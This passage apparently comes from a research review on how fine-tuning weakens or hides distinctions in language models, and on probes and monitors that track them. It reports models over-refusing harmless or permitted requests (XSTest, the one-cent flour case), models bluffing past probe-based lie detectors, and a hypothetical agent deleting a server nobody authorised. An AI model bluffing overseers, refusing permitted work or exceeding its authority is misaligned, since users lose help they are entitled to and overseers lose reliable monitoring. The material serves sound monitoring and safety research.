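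Shi and colleagues also report that the model's honesty rebounded after only 60 steps of training on examples of when to decline. This is weaker evidence than the probe results. Their main score, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. A model that declines everything scores 67 on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The retraining raised F1 from 56.5 to 68.6 on FalseQA, a set of questions built on false premises, but the gap between the model's refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points. On this test, the model had mostly become more willing to decline questions in general. But the gap widened on two of the other four tests, from 17 to 32 points on one and from 50 to 54 on the other.

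Questions can also be unanswerable for different reasons. A maths problem may omit a number, a passage may not contain the answer, or nobody may be able to answer the question. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes for all three kinds in six open models. When they tested a probe on the kind of data it had learned from, the average AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. Probes also carried over between two sets of maths problems (0.77 to 0.97) and between two sets of passages (0.77 to 0.90). But a probe trained on one set of questions that nobody can answer scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on maths problems with missing information.

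Wording accounts for some of the high scores. For questions that nobody can answer, a classifier given only the words reached 0.94. After the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that the words could predict, a probe still reached 0.81 to 0.92 on one of these sets, so the models represent something more than vocabulary. An overseer of a guessing model needs to recognise a question that has an answer this particular model hasn't learned, and none of these three kinds is quite that.

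A probe's performance also depends on the examples used to train it. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained some probes on unanswerable questions paired with a related passage, such as a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. They trained others on the same questions with the passage deleted. On new questions with passages, the first kind reached an AUROC of 0.947 in one model and the second reached 0.923. Researchers who refit a probe after fine-tuning should therefore reuse the same training examples, or they could mistake the effect of different examples for a change in the model.

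### What guessing rates can show

A simpler way to study guessing is to look only at a model's answers. A model's guessing rate is how often it gives an answer, instead of declining, on questions it can't answer correctly. A model with a low guessing rate doesn't necessarily represent the limits of its knowledge well.

Suppose two models each have an internal signal of whether they know an answer, with the same d′ of 2 between known and unknown questions. Each model answers when its signal passes a threshold. A model with a low threshold could answer 60% of unknown questions and 99% of known ones, while one with a higher threshold could answer 5% of unknown questions but only 64% of known ones. Their guessing rates would differ by a factor of 12 even though both models represent the distinction equally well.

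Bottman and Oblomkov showed how far a reward can move this threshold. They trained a small model on school maths problems, scoring a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer with a penalty. The model declined 1% to 3% of problems when the penalty was about 0.6, and at least 99% when it was about 9.4. At the higher penalty, it declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model can therefore have a guessing rate near zero even though it no longer acts on the difference between what it knows and what it does not.

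Comparing the guessing rates of different models also can't show what fine-tuning did to any one of them. To find out whether fine-tuning damaged the distinction, a researcher would need to ask the same model the same questions before and after, record how often each version declined questions it could answer, and probe the hidden states.

### When the direction rotates

Even if reward training preserves a distinction, it may change how the model encodes it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on maths problems. New probes had an AUROC of 1.00 in both versions at separating problems that call for reasoning from questions that call for recalling a fact. But the cosine between the directions the probes used before and after GRPO averaged 0.45 across layers (an angle of about 64 degrees) and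 fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network (about 80 degrees).

A turn of 64 degrees would leave an old probe with 45% of its d′ if hidden states scattered equally in every direction, but real ones don't. When a task is this easy, many different directions can separate the classes. Even within the original model, the directions found by two methods had an average cosine of only 0.85. A classifier that used only the words in the questions also reached 0.99. Nabi's result therefore shows that a new probe's success is no evidence that an old one still works, but not that the old one would fail.

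The logic-puzzle experiment tested an old probe directly after GRPO, and the probe's ranking held up much better than its cutoff. If an overseer had used the probe as a lie detector, it would have raised an alarm whenever the model answered "derivable" but the probe's score indicated "underivable". This detector would have been least reliable in the collapsed models, which had learned to bluff, catching between 2% and 45% of their false claims.

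A monitor can fail without any further training of the model if nobody refits it. Kamiński and colleagues applied probes trained on single questions to conversations in which a user revealed a task one detail at a time. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55, at or below chance. Even at its best layer, the old probe typically classified the user's information as sufficient one or two turns too early.

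Checking a truth monitor takes more work than checking one for harmful requests, because someone has to establish what is true. One way to do this is to create cases with known answers. Bottman and Oblomkov made their buggy programs by changing a working program in one place and keeping only the versions that failed a test. An overseer could run a few hundred such programs through the model after each round of training, then reset the monitor's cutoff or refit the probe if the scores had shifted.

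## How does a narrowed model behave on edge cases?

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) pairs the question "How do I blow up a house?" with "How do I blow up a balloon?". One of the paper's fine-tuned models refused both. Violent wording and harmful intent usually occur together, so training seldom forces a model to separate them. Suppose they agree in 98 of every 100 training requests. A model that judges by wording alone would be right on 98% of those requests, and on about 98% of any test drawn from the same source, but it would be wrong on every request where wording and intent differ.

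Those 2% are edge cases, where the feature that training rewards and one that it mostly ignores do not coincide. If fine-tuning has weakened a distinction, the damage should appear there first and will not show up in average accuracy.

### What telling the model can reveal

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model which distinction matters. Suppose the prompt tells the server-deleting agent to obey only a server's owner.

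If fine-tuning has erased the difference between owners and strangers, the instruction can make the agent more cautious, but the agent will refuse owners as often as strangers. If the distinction has moved to a new direction, the agent will obey the instruction only if its later layers can use that direction. If the distinction is still present but unused, the instruction may make the agent use it again, unless training has also weakened the effect of instructions.

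Success therefore rules out erasure, but failure is consistent with all three outcomes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. By that standard, some distinctions that a probe could still detect would count as erased.

### Training towards one side of a disagreement

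Dierking and colleagues ran the most extensive test of such instructions. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite sides of one of six dimensions of cultural values. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. Other dimensions include individualism versus collectivism and deference to authority versus equal standing.

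The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side of each dimension, making twelve runs per model. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family, to see whether the effects reached topics absent from training.

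The test had three parts. The default test asked the question without mentioning a viewpoint. The steering test described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. The recognition test asked only which answer better matched the principle. To pass a question on the steering or recognition test, a model had to choose correctly for both sides. Random guessing would pass about 25% of questions, and a model that chose the same answer for both sides would pass none.

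The table shows Llama-3.1's results on the test questions, averaged over the runs. It also covers a smaller experiment on political survey questions, where the two sides are the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The last column shows the effect of extra training on recognition questions.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
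|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday decisions: trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Everyday decisions: follows both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Everyday decisions: recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Political questions: follows both sides | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Political questions: recognises both sides | 13% | 33% | 64% |

Steering on everyday decisions dropped to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The loss was as severe on new topics. On questions about work and about family, the final models chose the trained side by default 99% of the time and followed both sides on 1% of questions.

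These scores compare the probabilities of the letters A and B. In the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, steering was no higher than 0.9%. The loss is therefore not explained by the fact that some trained models gave both letters little probability because they had learned to answer in whole sentences.

Deployed models have many training objectives, so they may not narrow this much. But *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared released instruction-tuned models with their base versions and found that the tuned models were generally worse at adapting to examples in the prompt when the task depended heavily on those examples.

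### How hard training pushes

In RLHF and DPO, raising a setting called β weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If one answer earns Δ more reward than the other, the best policy under this objective has

new odds = old odds × exp(βΔ)

A reward gap of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by 1.05 when β is 5 and by about 22,000 when β is 1,000. A slight preference in the training data can therefore become a near-certain answer.

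The RLHF runs broadly followed this pattern. Models chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at a β of 5 and 92% at 1,000. When Dierking and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate a population split 75 to 25, models at the strongest setting still chose the trained side on 93% of questions. With a 55 to 45 split, they chose it on 70%, partly because the reward model often failed to favour the majority's answer.

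Greater pressure also made the models harder to steer on multiple-choice questions. Under DPO, steering and recognition stayed above 80% at a β of 0.5 but fell below 25% at a β of 20. But when RLHF models gave free-form answers, the ones trained at low β were the hardest to steer. Longer training reduced steering in both formats, so the evidence that longer training does harm is stronger than the evidence about β.

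### Can't tell, or doesn't act on it?

On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. Dierking and colleagues take this as a sign that steering usually fails because the model can't tell which answer fits the requested view, and only occasionally because it can tell but doesn't comply. If they are right, training has come close to erasing the distinction.

Their default results make erasure unlikely. To choose the individualist answer on 99% of questions about a new topic, a model has to tell the individualist answer from the collectivist one. Each question has only two answers, so the one it avoids is the one the opposite instruction calls for. The model must still have enough information to separate the two sides, even if it no longer connects that information to the description in the prompt.

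The low recognition scores fit this explanation. A model that had lost the distinction and guessed would pass about 25% of questions, but the trained models passed 11%, which suggests that they often gave the same answer whichever side the prompt described. The recognition prompt shows the same question and two answers as in training, so a habit of picking the trained answer could have carried over. If it did, the two tests partly measured the same failure.

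Answers in the model's own words show the same pattern. A judge model rated them from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the requested side. When told to argue for the side opposed to its training, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before fine-tuning and 5.12 after it. At a checkpoint where it followed both sides on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions, it still scored 4.89, so on average it argued for the requested side. By the standard of *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, the same ability would count as erased in one format and concealed in the other.

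The model probably kept most of the difference between the two sides but didn't use it, though the drop from 6.28 to 5.12 could mean that some of the difference was lost. Probing the hidden states would test this directly, but nobody did so.

### Was the ability hidden or relearned?

The recognition training started from the final Llama-3.1 models. The researchers showed the models the original training questions with a description of one side or the other, and trained them to pick the matching answer. The training included no instructions to adopt a view. After a few updates, steering and recognition both passed 90% on the test questions, and the gain extended to work and family questions.

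In ten of the twelve runs, the model kept its trained default at least 92% of the time. In one of the other two, where the model was trained towards a short-term outlook, the rate fell to 35%.

A fast recovery suggests that the ability was hidden, but this one could include a good deal of new learning. Recognition ended at 94%, compared with 76% before any of this training, and on political questions it ended at 64%, compared with 13%. The gains above those original levels can't be recovered ability. The recognition and steering prompts are also similar, so practice on one could have directly taught the model the other, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge.

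Psychologists faced the same problem with human memory. They distinguish what a person has stored from what the person can access. Since Ebbinghaus's work in the 1880s, they have measured "savings", which is how much less time a person needs to relearn something than to learn it the first time. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) recounts that older neural networks also show savings, and that training them on unrelated associations can restore forgotten ones.

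Measuring savings, meaning faster relearning of lost knowledge, requires a comparison with a learner that never had that knowledge. In their grammar experiments, Luo and colleagues found that after a short fine-tuning run, the network relearned most levels of the suppressed rules faster than a new network learned them. After a very long run, it had lost nearly all of that advantage and relearned some levels more slowly than a new network did. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) used a similar control for networks made to forget part of their training data. It retrained networks without those data, then gave both the retrained networks and the ones made to forget five of the forgotten examples. For two of the forgetting methods, the networks made to forget recovered sooner than the retrained ones.

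Another safeguard is to keep the answers out of the retraining data. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains a model on paragraphs that discuss a forgotten subject but leave out direct answers to the test questions, so a recovery suggests that the knowledge was suppressed. The new topics in the values experiment serve a similar purpose, but the model may still have learned a general skill of matching answers to descriptions. A stricter test would retrain the individualism model to recognise attitudes to authority, then check whether it could follow collectivist instructions again.

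There is also reason to expect a one-sided model to stay stuck without such help. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found that old facts stayed hidden in a pretrained model when the new facts shared a feature that predicted their answers. The same internal shift helped with every new fact, so training never reversed it. A shift towards individualist answers would likewise help on every question in a one-sided training set. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that, in a small network, training other outputs can be enough to weaken a feature, though stronger probes still find it. It does not claim that language models behave the same way.

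### Setting how often each side appears

Dierking and colleagues also tried to prevent the narrow default. Their method, stance-distribution matching, lets a developer specify how often each side should appear and penalises the model for departing from that target. In theory, the best policy then mixes the two aims as

new share ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If ordinary RLHF would give one side 99% of answers and the target is an even split, an α of 0.5 gives that side 91%, and an α of 0.99 gives it 51%. Within each side, the method leaves the relative probabilities of different answers as ordinary RLHF would have them.

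One judge model identifies which questions involve the chosen dimension, and another rates where each answer falls on it. In two trial runs, the divergence between the mix of views and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. A different dimension, which had no such target, became more one-sided, as the reward was designed to make it.

The method matches the mix across all relevant questions, so a model could meet the target by being one-sided on each question but in different directions. The method also controls only the model's default behavior, and the paper leaves open whether the resulting model is any easier to steer.

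### Refusing to help with a balloon

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, the opposite of the weakened refusals described earlier. The XSTest benchmark includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as "How can I smash my exam next week?". *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links refusals of such requests to a loss of variance in a model's middle layers.

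Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples per run, varying the share that paired unsafe requests with refusals. The model refused 63% of harmless requests when trained with no such examples, 84% when they made up 40% of the training data, and 97% when they made up all of it. Over the same range, a score for the structure of the hidden states fell from 1.0 to 0.85 and then 0.75. Across all eleven mixtures, the correlation between this score and the refusal rate was about −0.94.

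The correlation is strong but is weak evidence of cause, because the amount of safety data could have driven both. The starting figure of 63% also means that most of the false refusals occurred without any safety examples. Liu and colleagues describe a collapse of variance roughly halfway through the network, but their score is the cosine between one main direction of variation in each model and the corresponding direction in the model trained without safety data. The score would fall if the direction turned, even if the variance stayed the same.

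They also intervened by adding a term to the training loss that changes how variance spreads across directions in the middle layers. The model's XSTest score, where higher means fewer false refusals, rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and its scores on the safety benchmarks rose as well. This could have been good causal evidence, but the paper contradicts itself about what the term does. The abstract describes a penalty on concentrating variance in a few directions. The formula is

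added loss = −(variance in the top few directions / total variance)

Training minimises the loss, so this formula rewards concentration. If the researchers used it as printed, greater concentration went with fewer false refusals, which is the reverse of their explanation. The added term seems to help, but it is unclear why.

Kim and Kim provide better causal evidence about the effect of training data. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 unsafe requests, and changed only the form of the refusals. In each version of the data, the refusals contained a stock apology followed by reasons, the apology alone, or the reasons alone. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless requests when trained on both parts, 48% when trained on the apology alone, and 71% when trained on the reasons alone.

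Compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests and rose from 2% to 6% on another, so the gain was not simply greater willingness to answer. If refusals are treated as a detector of harm, d′, which measures how well they separate harmful from harmless requests, is about 1.8 for the model trained on both parts. For the model trained on reasons alone, it is 2.6 with the first harmful set and 2.1 with the second. Compliance with the harmless requests rose to 80% when the reasons named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, compared with 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior".

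A stock apology has the same wording whatever the request, so after the first few words, representing what made the request harmful does not help the model predict the rest. An explanation about counterfeiting is hard to predict without that information. This may be why the reasons helped, although the researchers did not use probes to check whether the other models had kept the distinction.

Existing chat models often seem to keep the distinction. In these models, Cao and colleagues' end-of-request probes rarely classified such harmless requests as harmful.

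### A cent over the limit

People also treat a rule differently depending on how badly a case breaks it. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and a range of models ten situations, each with a stated policy and six levels of violation. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. While 92.3% of the people would buy it, the models, released in 2024 and 2025, nearly always refused.

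People's answers varied with the size of the violation. For example, 59.6% would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 90.6% would refuse at 15 miles outside. The models refused at nearly the same high rate regardless of the violation's size. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people at all 60 combinations of situation and violation size. Google's Gemini models were the most flexible, but still refused significantly more often than people at 48 of the 60.

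Prompting helped little. When asked to reason about consequences, GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour, saying that overspending by a cent might upset the friend. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rates and those of humans only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. But neither prompt stated that the size of the violation mattered, so this is a weak test of whether an instruction can restore a distinction.

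Fine-tuning on people's answers worked better. The table shows the average gap from human refusal rates in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes or no only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Yes or no with an explanation | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| With an explanation, tested on other situations | 23.6 | 15.8 |

For GPT-4o, 50 answers with explanations had more effect than 303 without, although the two sets covered slightly different situations. For Gemini, with 303 answers of each kind, the answers without explanations worked slightly better. Only the GPT-4o results support the abstract's claim that explanations are critical. Explanations may matter most when there are few examples.

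DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models' refusal rates matched people's far better when the levels of violation were in their true order than when they were shuffled, so the models had not simply become more lenient. Fifty examples about one situation are also too few to teach a model that $10.01 is closer to $10 than $25 is. Before this fine-tuning, the models almost certainly represented the size of the violation but gave it little weight. This is probably another case of an unread distinction. The study did not test base models, so whether earlier fine-tuning caused this is unknown.

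Overseers sometimes want strictness. The friend did set a limit, and an agent that treats limits as approximate may delete a server that nobody authorised it to touch. Training on one situation made the models more flexible in the others. A developer who teaches an agent to overspend by a cent should therefore check how it now handles permissions, which none of the ten situations covered.

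## What keeps a distinction or brings it back?

A developer who wants an agent to keep distinguishing a server's owner from a stranger can change the labels or rewards, add a penalty to the loss, train the hidden states towards a chosen arrangement, or leave the model unchanged and repair the monitor.

### Labels finer than the task needs

Suppose a model learns to sort requests into easy and hard. Splitting each label in two, according to whether the request is authorised, makes authorisation relevant to the objective. Adding up the probabilities of the two "hard" labels still gives the original answer. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show that the loss on the finer labels has two parts:

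loss on fine labels = loss on broad labels + loss within the broad class

The first part is the negative logarithm of the total probability on the right broad class. The second is the negative logarithm of the share of that probability on the right fine label. If the model correctly puts 90% on "hard", split evenly between authorised and unauthorised, the first part is 0.11 and the second is 0.69. Training on broad labels reduces only the first part. Training on fine labels also reduces the second, which gives the weights that compute authorisation the gradient they otherwise lack. (Similarly, people who learned categories by predicting missing features had less trouble when a new dimension began to matter.)

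Training on finer labels can make a model better or worse at a broad classification task. Pirovano and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to sort pictures into two broad classes, using either the two broad labels or eight finer ones, and scored both on the broad task. The finer labels helped when there were few pictures relative to the size of the network. With more pictures, networks trained on the broad labels usually did better, because those trained on the finer labels also had to fit differences that the broad task did not need.

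Whether fine labels helped also depended on the grouping. They never helped when cats and dogs formed one class and cars and trucks the other, a grouping that doesn't require the network to separate cats from dogs. They helped consistently when cats and trucks formed one class and dogs and cars the other, which does require it.

Authorisation is closer to the first case, since both easy and hard requests can be authorised or unauthorised. A developer with plenty of task data should therefore expect finer labels to reduce performance somewhat. The loss may be smaller in a language model that already represents authorisation, but Pirovano and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. Finer labels also don't guarantee better behaviour. An agent could correctly label a request "unauthorised" and still delete the server, unless the reward depends on what it does after labelling.

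### Penalising changes in the output

A developer who has no labels for a distinction can borrow the penalty that RLHF uses to keep a model's outputs close to the original's. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities:

total loss = task loss + λ × KL(fine-tuned model, original model)

If the original model refuses a request with probability 0.95 and the fine-tuned model refuses it with probability 0.5, the divergence for that choice is 0.83. If the probabilities match, the divergence is zero.

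Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested this penalty on two models with 3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on maths or programming. They made 112 comparisons with the original models, on measures such as refusal, truthfulness and agreement with users' mistaken views. Without the penalty, the measures moved by an average of 4.68 percentage points, and 32 comparisons counted as shifts. With λ at 0.5, the average fell to 2.29 points and the number of shifts fell to 13. At that setting, another 53 comparisons were too uncertain to classify, so some of those may also have been shifts.

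The penalty also had a small effect on hidden states. In one model trained on maths, the distance between the average hidden state for requests it should refuse and the average for requests it should answer was 87% of its original size under a weak penalty and 92% under stronger ones. This measure ignores how widely the hidden states scatter around each average. Elcock and colleagues also measured them at the last token before the answer, where a change may reflect readiness to refuse more than recognition of harm.

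A KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. Fine-tuning without the penalty improved about as many measures as it worsened in a wider set of comparisons, and stronger penalties undid some of the improvements. If the original agent already deleted servers for strangers, the penalty would help preserve that behavior too.

The penalty can also make the task harder to learn. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to stop training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, from making a model misbehave generally. The KL penalty was effective, but models trained with it did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Mixing in ordinary instruction data did not hinder learning, but it gave less protection and made answers less coherent. The best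 results overall came from mixing in examples that the original model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did.

The extra memory needed to calculate a penalty depends on the kind of fine-tuning. The developers of Palmyra x6, a model with 744 billion parameters, had to load a second, frozen copy of the model to calculate theirs, according to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026). With a low-rank adapter, a developer can get the original model's outputs by switching the adapter off, which needs little extra memory.

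### Penalising changes in hidden states

A simpler form of the penalty that Hossain and colleagues used on guard models is proportional to the squared distance between the model's new and original hidden states on the same prompts.

*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) develops a version for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on one image task at a time, such as classifying satellite photographs, then trained new probes on other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning usually made these probes less accurate, so the damage was more than a change in the direction that encodes a distinction. Penalising changes to the weights reduced the damage, and penalising changes to the hidden states reduced it further without hurting performance on the new task. Preserving only the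 last layer did not work well, so the penalty has to cover several layers.

Such a penalty may still do little to preserve a narrow distinction. Suppose fine-tuning shifts each of the 4,096 numbers in every hidden state by 0.1. The squared distance is about 41, although a constant shift leaves d′ unchanged. Closing a gap of 2 between authorised and unauthorised requests by moving each state 1 towards the other group gives a squared distance of only 1. The penalty is therefore about 41 times as large for the harmless shift as for the complete loss of the distinction. If every prompt in the penalty set is authorised, fine-tuning can move the states for unauthorised requests into the authorised group without increasing the penalty.

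Even well-preserved hidden states don't guarantee safe behaviour. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) reports safety failures in models whose hidden states before and after training had an average CKA, a similarity score with a maximum of 1, above 0.988. Training on harmless financial data raised the success rate of attacks on the model from 4.5% to 81%. The paper concludes that the failure was in the output, not the hidden states.

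That would be consistent with a model that still represents the distinction without using it, but CKA can stay this high even when a feature has disappeared completely. A probe for harmful requests would be a better test.

The paper's remedy combines both kinds of penalty. During training, it searches for small disturbances that push the outputs furthest from the original model's, and trains the model to resist them. It also penalises changes to the hidden states, most heavily in the layers that drift most. With both penalties, 2% of attacks succeeded after the financial training, and the model solved 78% of a set of programming problems, compared with 72% after ordinary fine-tuning.

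Other defences in the comparison did much worse. One, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal inputs in the direction that increases the task loss. After fine-tuning on harmless medical data, attacks succeeded 99% of the time with Vaccine, compared with 14% with no defence. A developer should therefore test a safety method on the kind of data it will be used with, because a method built for harmful data can make a model easier to attack when the data is ordinary.

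Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, give a reason to constrain more than the hidden states. For small changes, and before the layer applies its nonlinear function,

change in a layer's output ≈ old weights × change in its input + change in weights × old input

A penalty on the hidden states entering the layer controls the first term, but the second term can still stop the layer from using a distinction that reaches it, leaving the distinction unread. For a given prompt, a layer's input changes only if earlier weights have changed, so a tight enough constraint on every layer's weights would control both terms. This makes Peng and colleagues' further claim, that constraining weights alone is insufficient, less convincing. Their method constrains weights and hidden states together, using harmful prompts chosen in advance.

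### Training towards human similarity judgements

Penalties on drift can only preserve an arrangement the original model already has. AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind, gives vision models a new arrangement based on human judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started with a dataset in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. It contained millions of choices but only a few thousand pictures. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that powerful models fine-tuned directly on so few pictures overfit and forget many of their earlier skills.

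The researchers therefore froze a pretrained model and trained only a small adapter on top of it to predict people's choices. This teacher model then judged millions of new triplets drawn from about a million pictures. For each triplet it gave a probability that each pair was the most alike:

probability of a pair = exp(its similarity / τ) / sum of the same quantity over all three pairs

where τ sets how decisive the judgement is. Similarities of 2, 1 and 0, with τ at 1, give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned other vision models to match these probabilities, with a penalty on changes to their weights.

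They tested the results on new judgements from 473 people. The table shows how often models picked the same picture as the majority, where guessing would score 33%. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Comparison | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | mostly 46–58% | 59–63% | 66% |
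| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

AligNet moved pictures of the same kind of thing closer together, but agreement on differences within a category mostly improved. Probes given one labelled example per class also did better in 32 of 40 tests, which included telling apart kinds of birds and flowers. These results fit the earlier point that shrinking distances, though a possible sign of acquired equivalence, need not reduce d′.

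The method doesn't require a developer to list the distinctions to keep, but it favours those that people notice when they compare things. Someone comparing three requests to delete servers might group them by wording and overlook who sent them. The researchers did not fine-tune any language models this way, so it is unknown whether the method would help them keep distinctions such as authorisation.

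### Repairing the monitor

If a distinction has moved, an overseer can repair the monitor without changing the model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) recommends retraining the probe on the new model whenever the original labelled texts are available, because retraining requires few resources and usually works better than transferring the old probe.

Duan tested a way to repair old probes that fail on the new model. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped states. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but probes for harmful requests and private information typically recovered almost all of it. Duan measured only how well the probes ranked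 examples, so an overseer should still check the alarm threshold.

A probe can also be designed from the start to depend less on direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that read how similar a hidden state is to those of a fixed set of reference examples. These similarities don't change if all the states rotate together. After one round of training Qwen2.5-7B on refusals, ordinary probes lost 8.1 points on average. The similarity-based probes lost no more than 1.2 points after any of the updates tested on that model.

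Some updates need no repair. Tsatsos found that how far the harmfulness direction turned did not predict how much accuracy the old probe would lose. To decide whether a repair is needed, an overseer should therefore test the old probe on labelled requests rather than rely on the angle.

The table matches the remedies to the three outcomes.

| Remedy | Would be erased | Has moved | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
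| Finer labels | Helps | Old monitor may still fail | Helps only if the action depends on the label |
| Penalty on output changes | May help indirectly | Little direct help | Can prevent it, if the original model used the distinction |
| Penalty on hidden-state changes | Helps | Can prevent it | Does not help by itself |
| Refitted or realigned monitor | Does not help | Helps | Old monitor already works, and behaviour stays the same |
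| Reward that depends on the distinction | Can teach it again | Old monitor may still fail | Helps |

When a model represents a distinction but doesn't use it, the model needs training that connects the distinction to its behavior. Recognition training did this for models that had learned one side of cultural disagreements.

### Distinctions nobody has named

The main objection to these remedies is that someone usually has to name a distinction before anyone can protect or test it. Developers can't add finer labels without choosing the categories, or train probes without labelled examples. Mukhoti and colleagues leave users to choose which datasets to check for forgetting, because nobody can list everything a large pretrained model has learned. A developer who didn't think of authorisation when writing a reward is unlikely to build a probe for it.

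General penalties on drift don't need a list of distinctions to keep. But a penalty on hidden states can miss a narrow distinction, as the example with 4,096 numbers shows, and a penalty on outputs protects only the behaviour that the chosen prompts bring out. Making either penalty strong enough to catch everything would also leave the model less able to learn.

Another reply is to test many distinctions at once. Tsatsos built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety to compare with the harmfulness direction, so tracking dozens is practical. But broad distinctions may survive when narrow ones do not. In Duan's tests, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, but in 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan suggests that private details, such as a phone number in otherwise similar text, may lie along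 low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Some of the training also targeted private information, which may explain part of the gap. Authorisation in a single header field is a similarly narrow distinction, so passing dozens of broad tests is weak evidence that it has survived.

Duan also trained a program to predict which probes would fail on the updated model before anyone ran them. For kinds of probe not in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual losses. Such predictions would help an overseer decide what to check first, but someone still has to build each probe.

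A third reply is to keep the original model and compare it with the fine-tuned one, without specifying which differences to look for. A crosscoder does this by learning one dictionary of features that reconstructs the hidden states of both models. A feature that contributes only to the original model's states might be a distinction that fine-tuning erased. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers this way. They found a feature in one model that controlled censorship of topics sensitive in China, and a feature in another that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

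Standard crosscoders favour features that both models share, because those reduce the reconstruction error for both at once, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known answers, this found more of the real differences but usually produced more false alarms. Differences are even harder to find after narrow fine-tuning, because most of the model stays the same. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) gave extra weight to directions that had changed, and found the features behind the trained behaviour in ten test models.

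Those ten models had gained something, such as a false belief or a tendency to misbehave, so the results are weaker evidence that a crosscoder would detect a loss. A crosscoder could find a lost distinction only if the comparison text contained examples of it. A distinction that the fine-tuned model still represents but no longer uses would probably appear as a feature shared by both models.

Keeping the original model is also useful when someone identifies a distinction only after fine-tuning. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong server, the developer can write a few hundred requests that differ in whether they are authorised and probe both versions. The comparison comes too late to prevent the deletion, but it can show whether fine-tuning weakened the distinction or the original model never had it.
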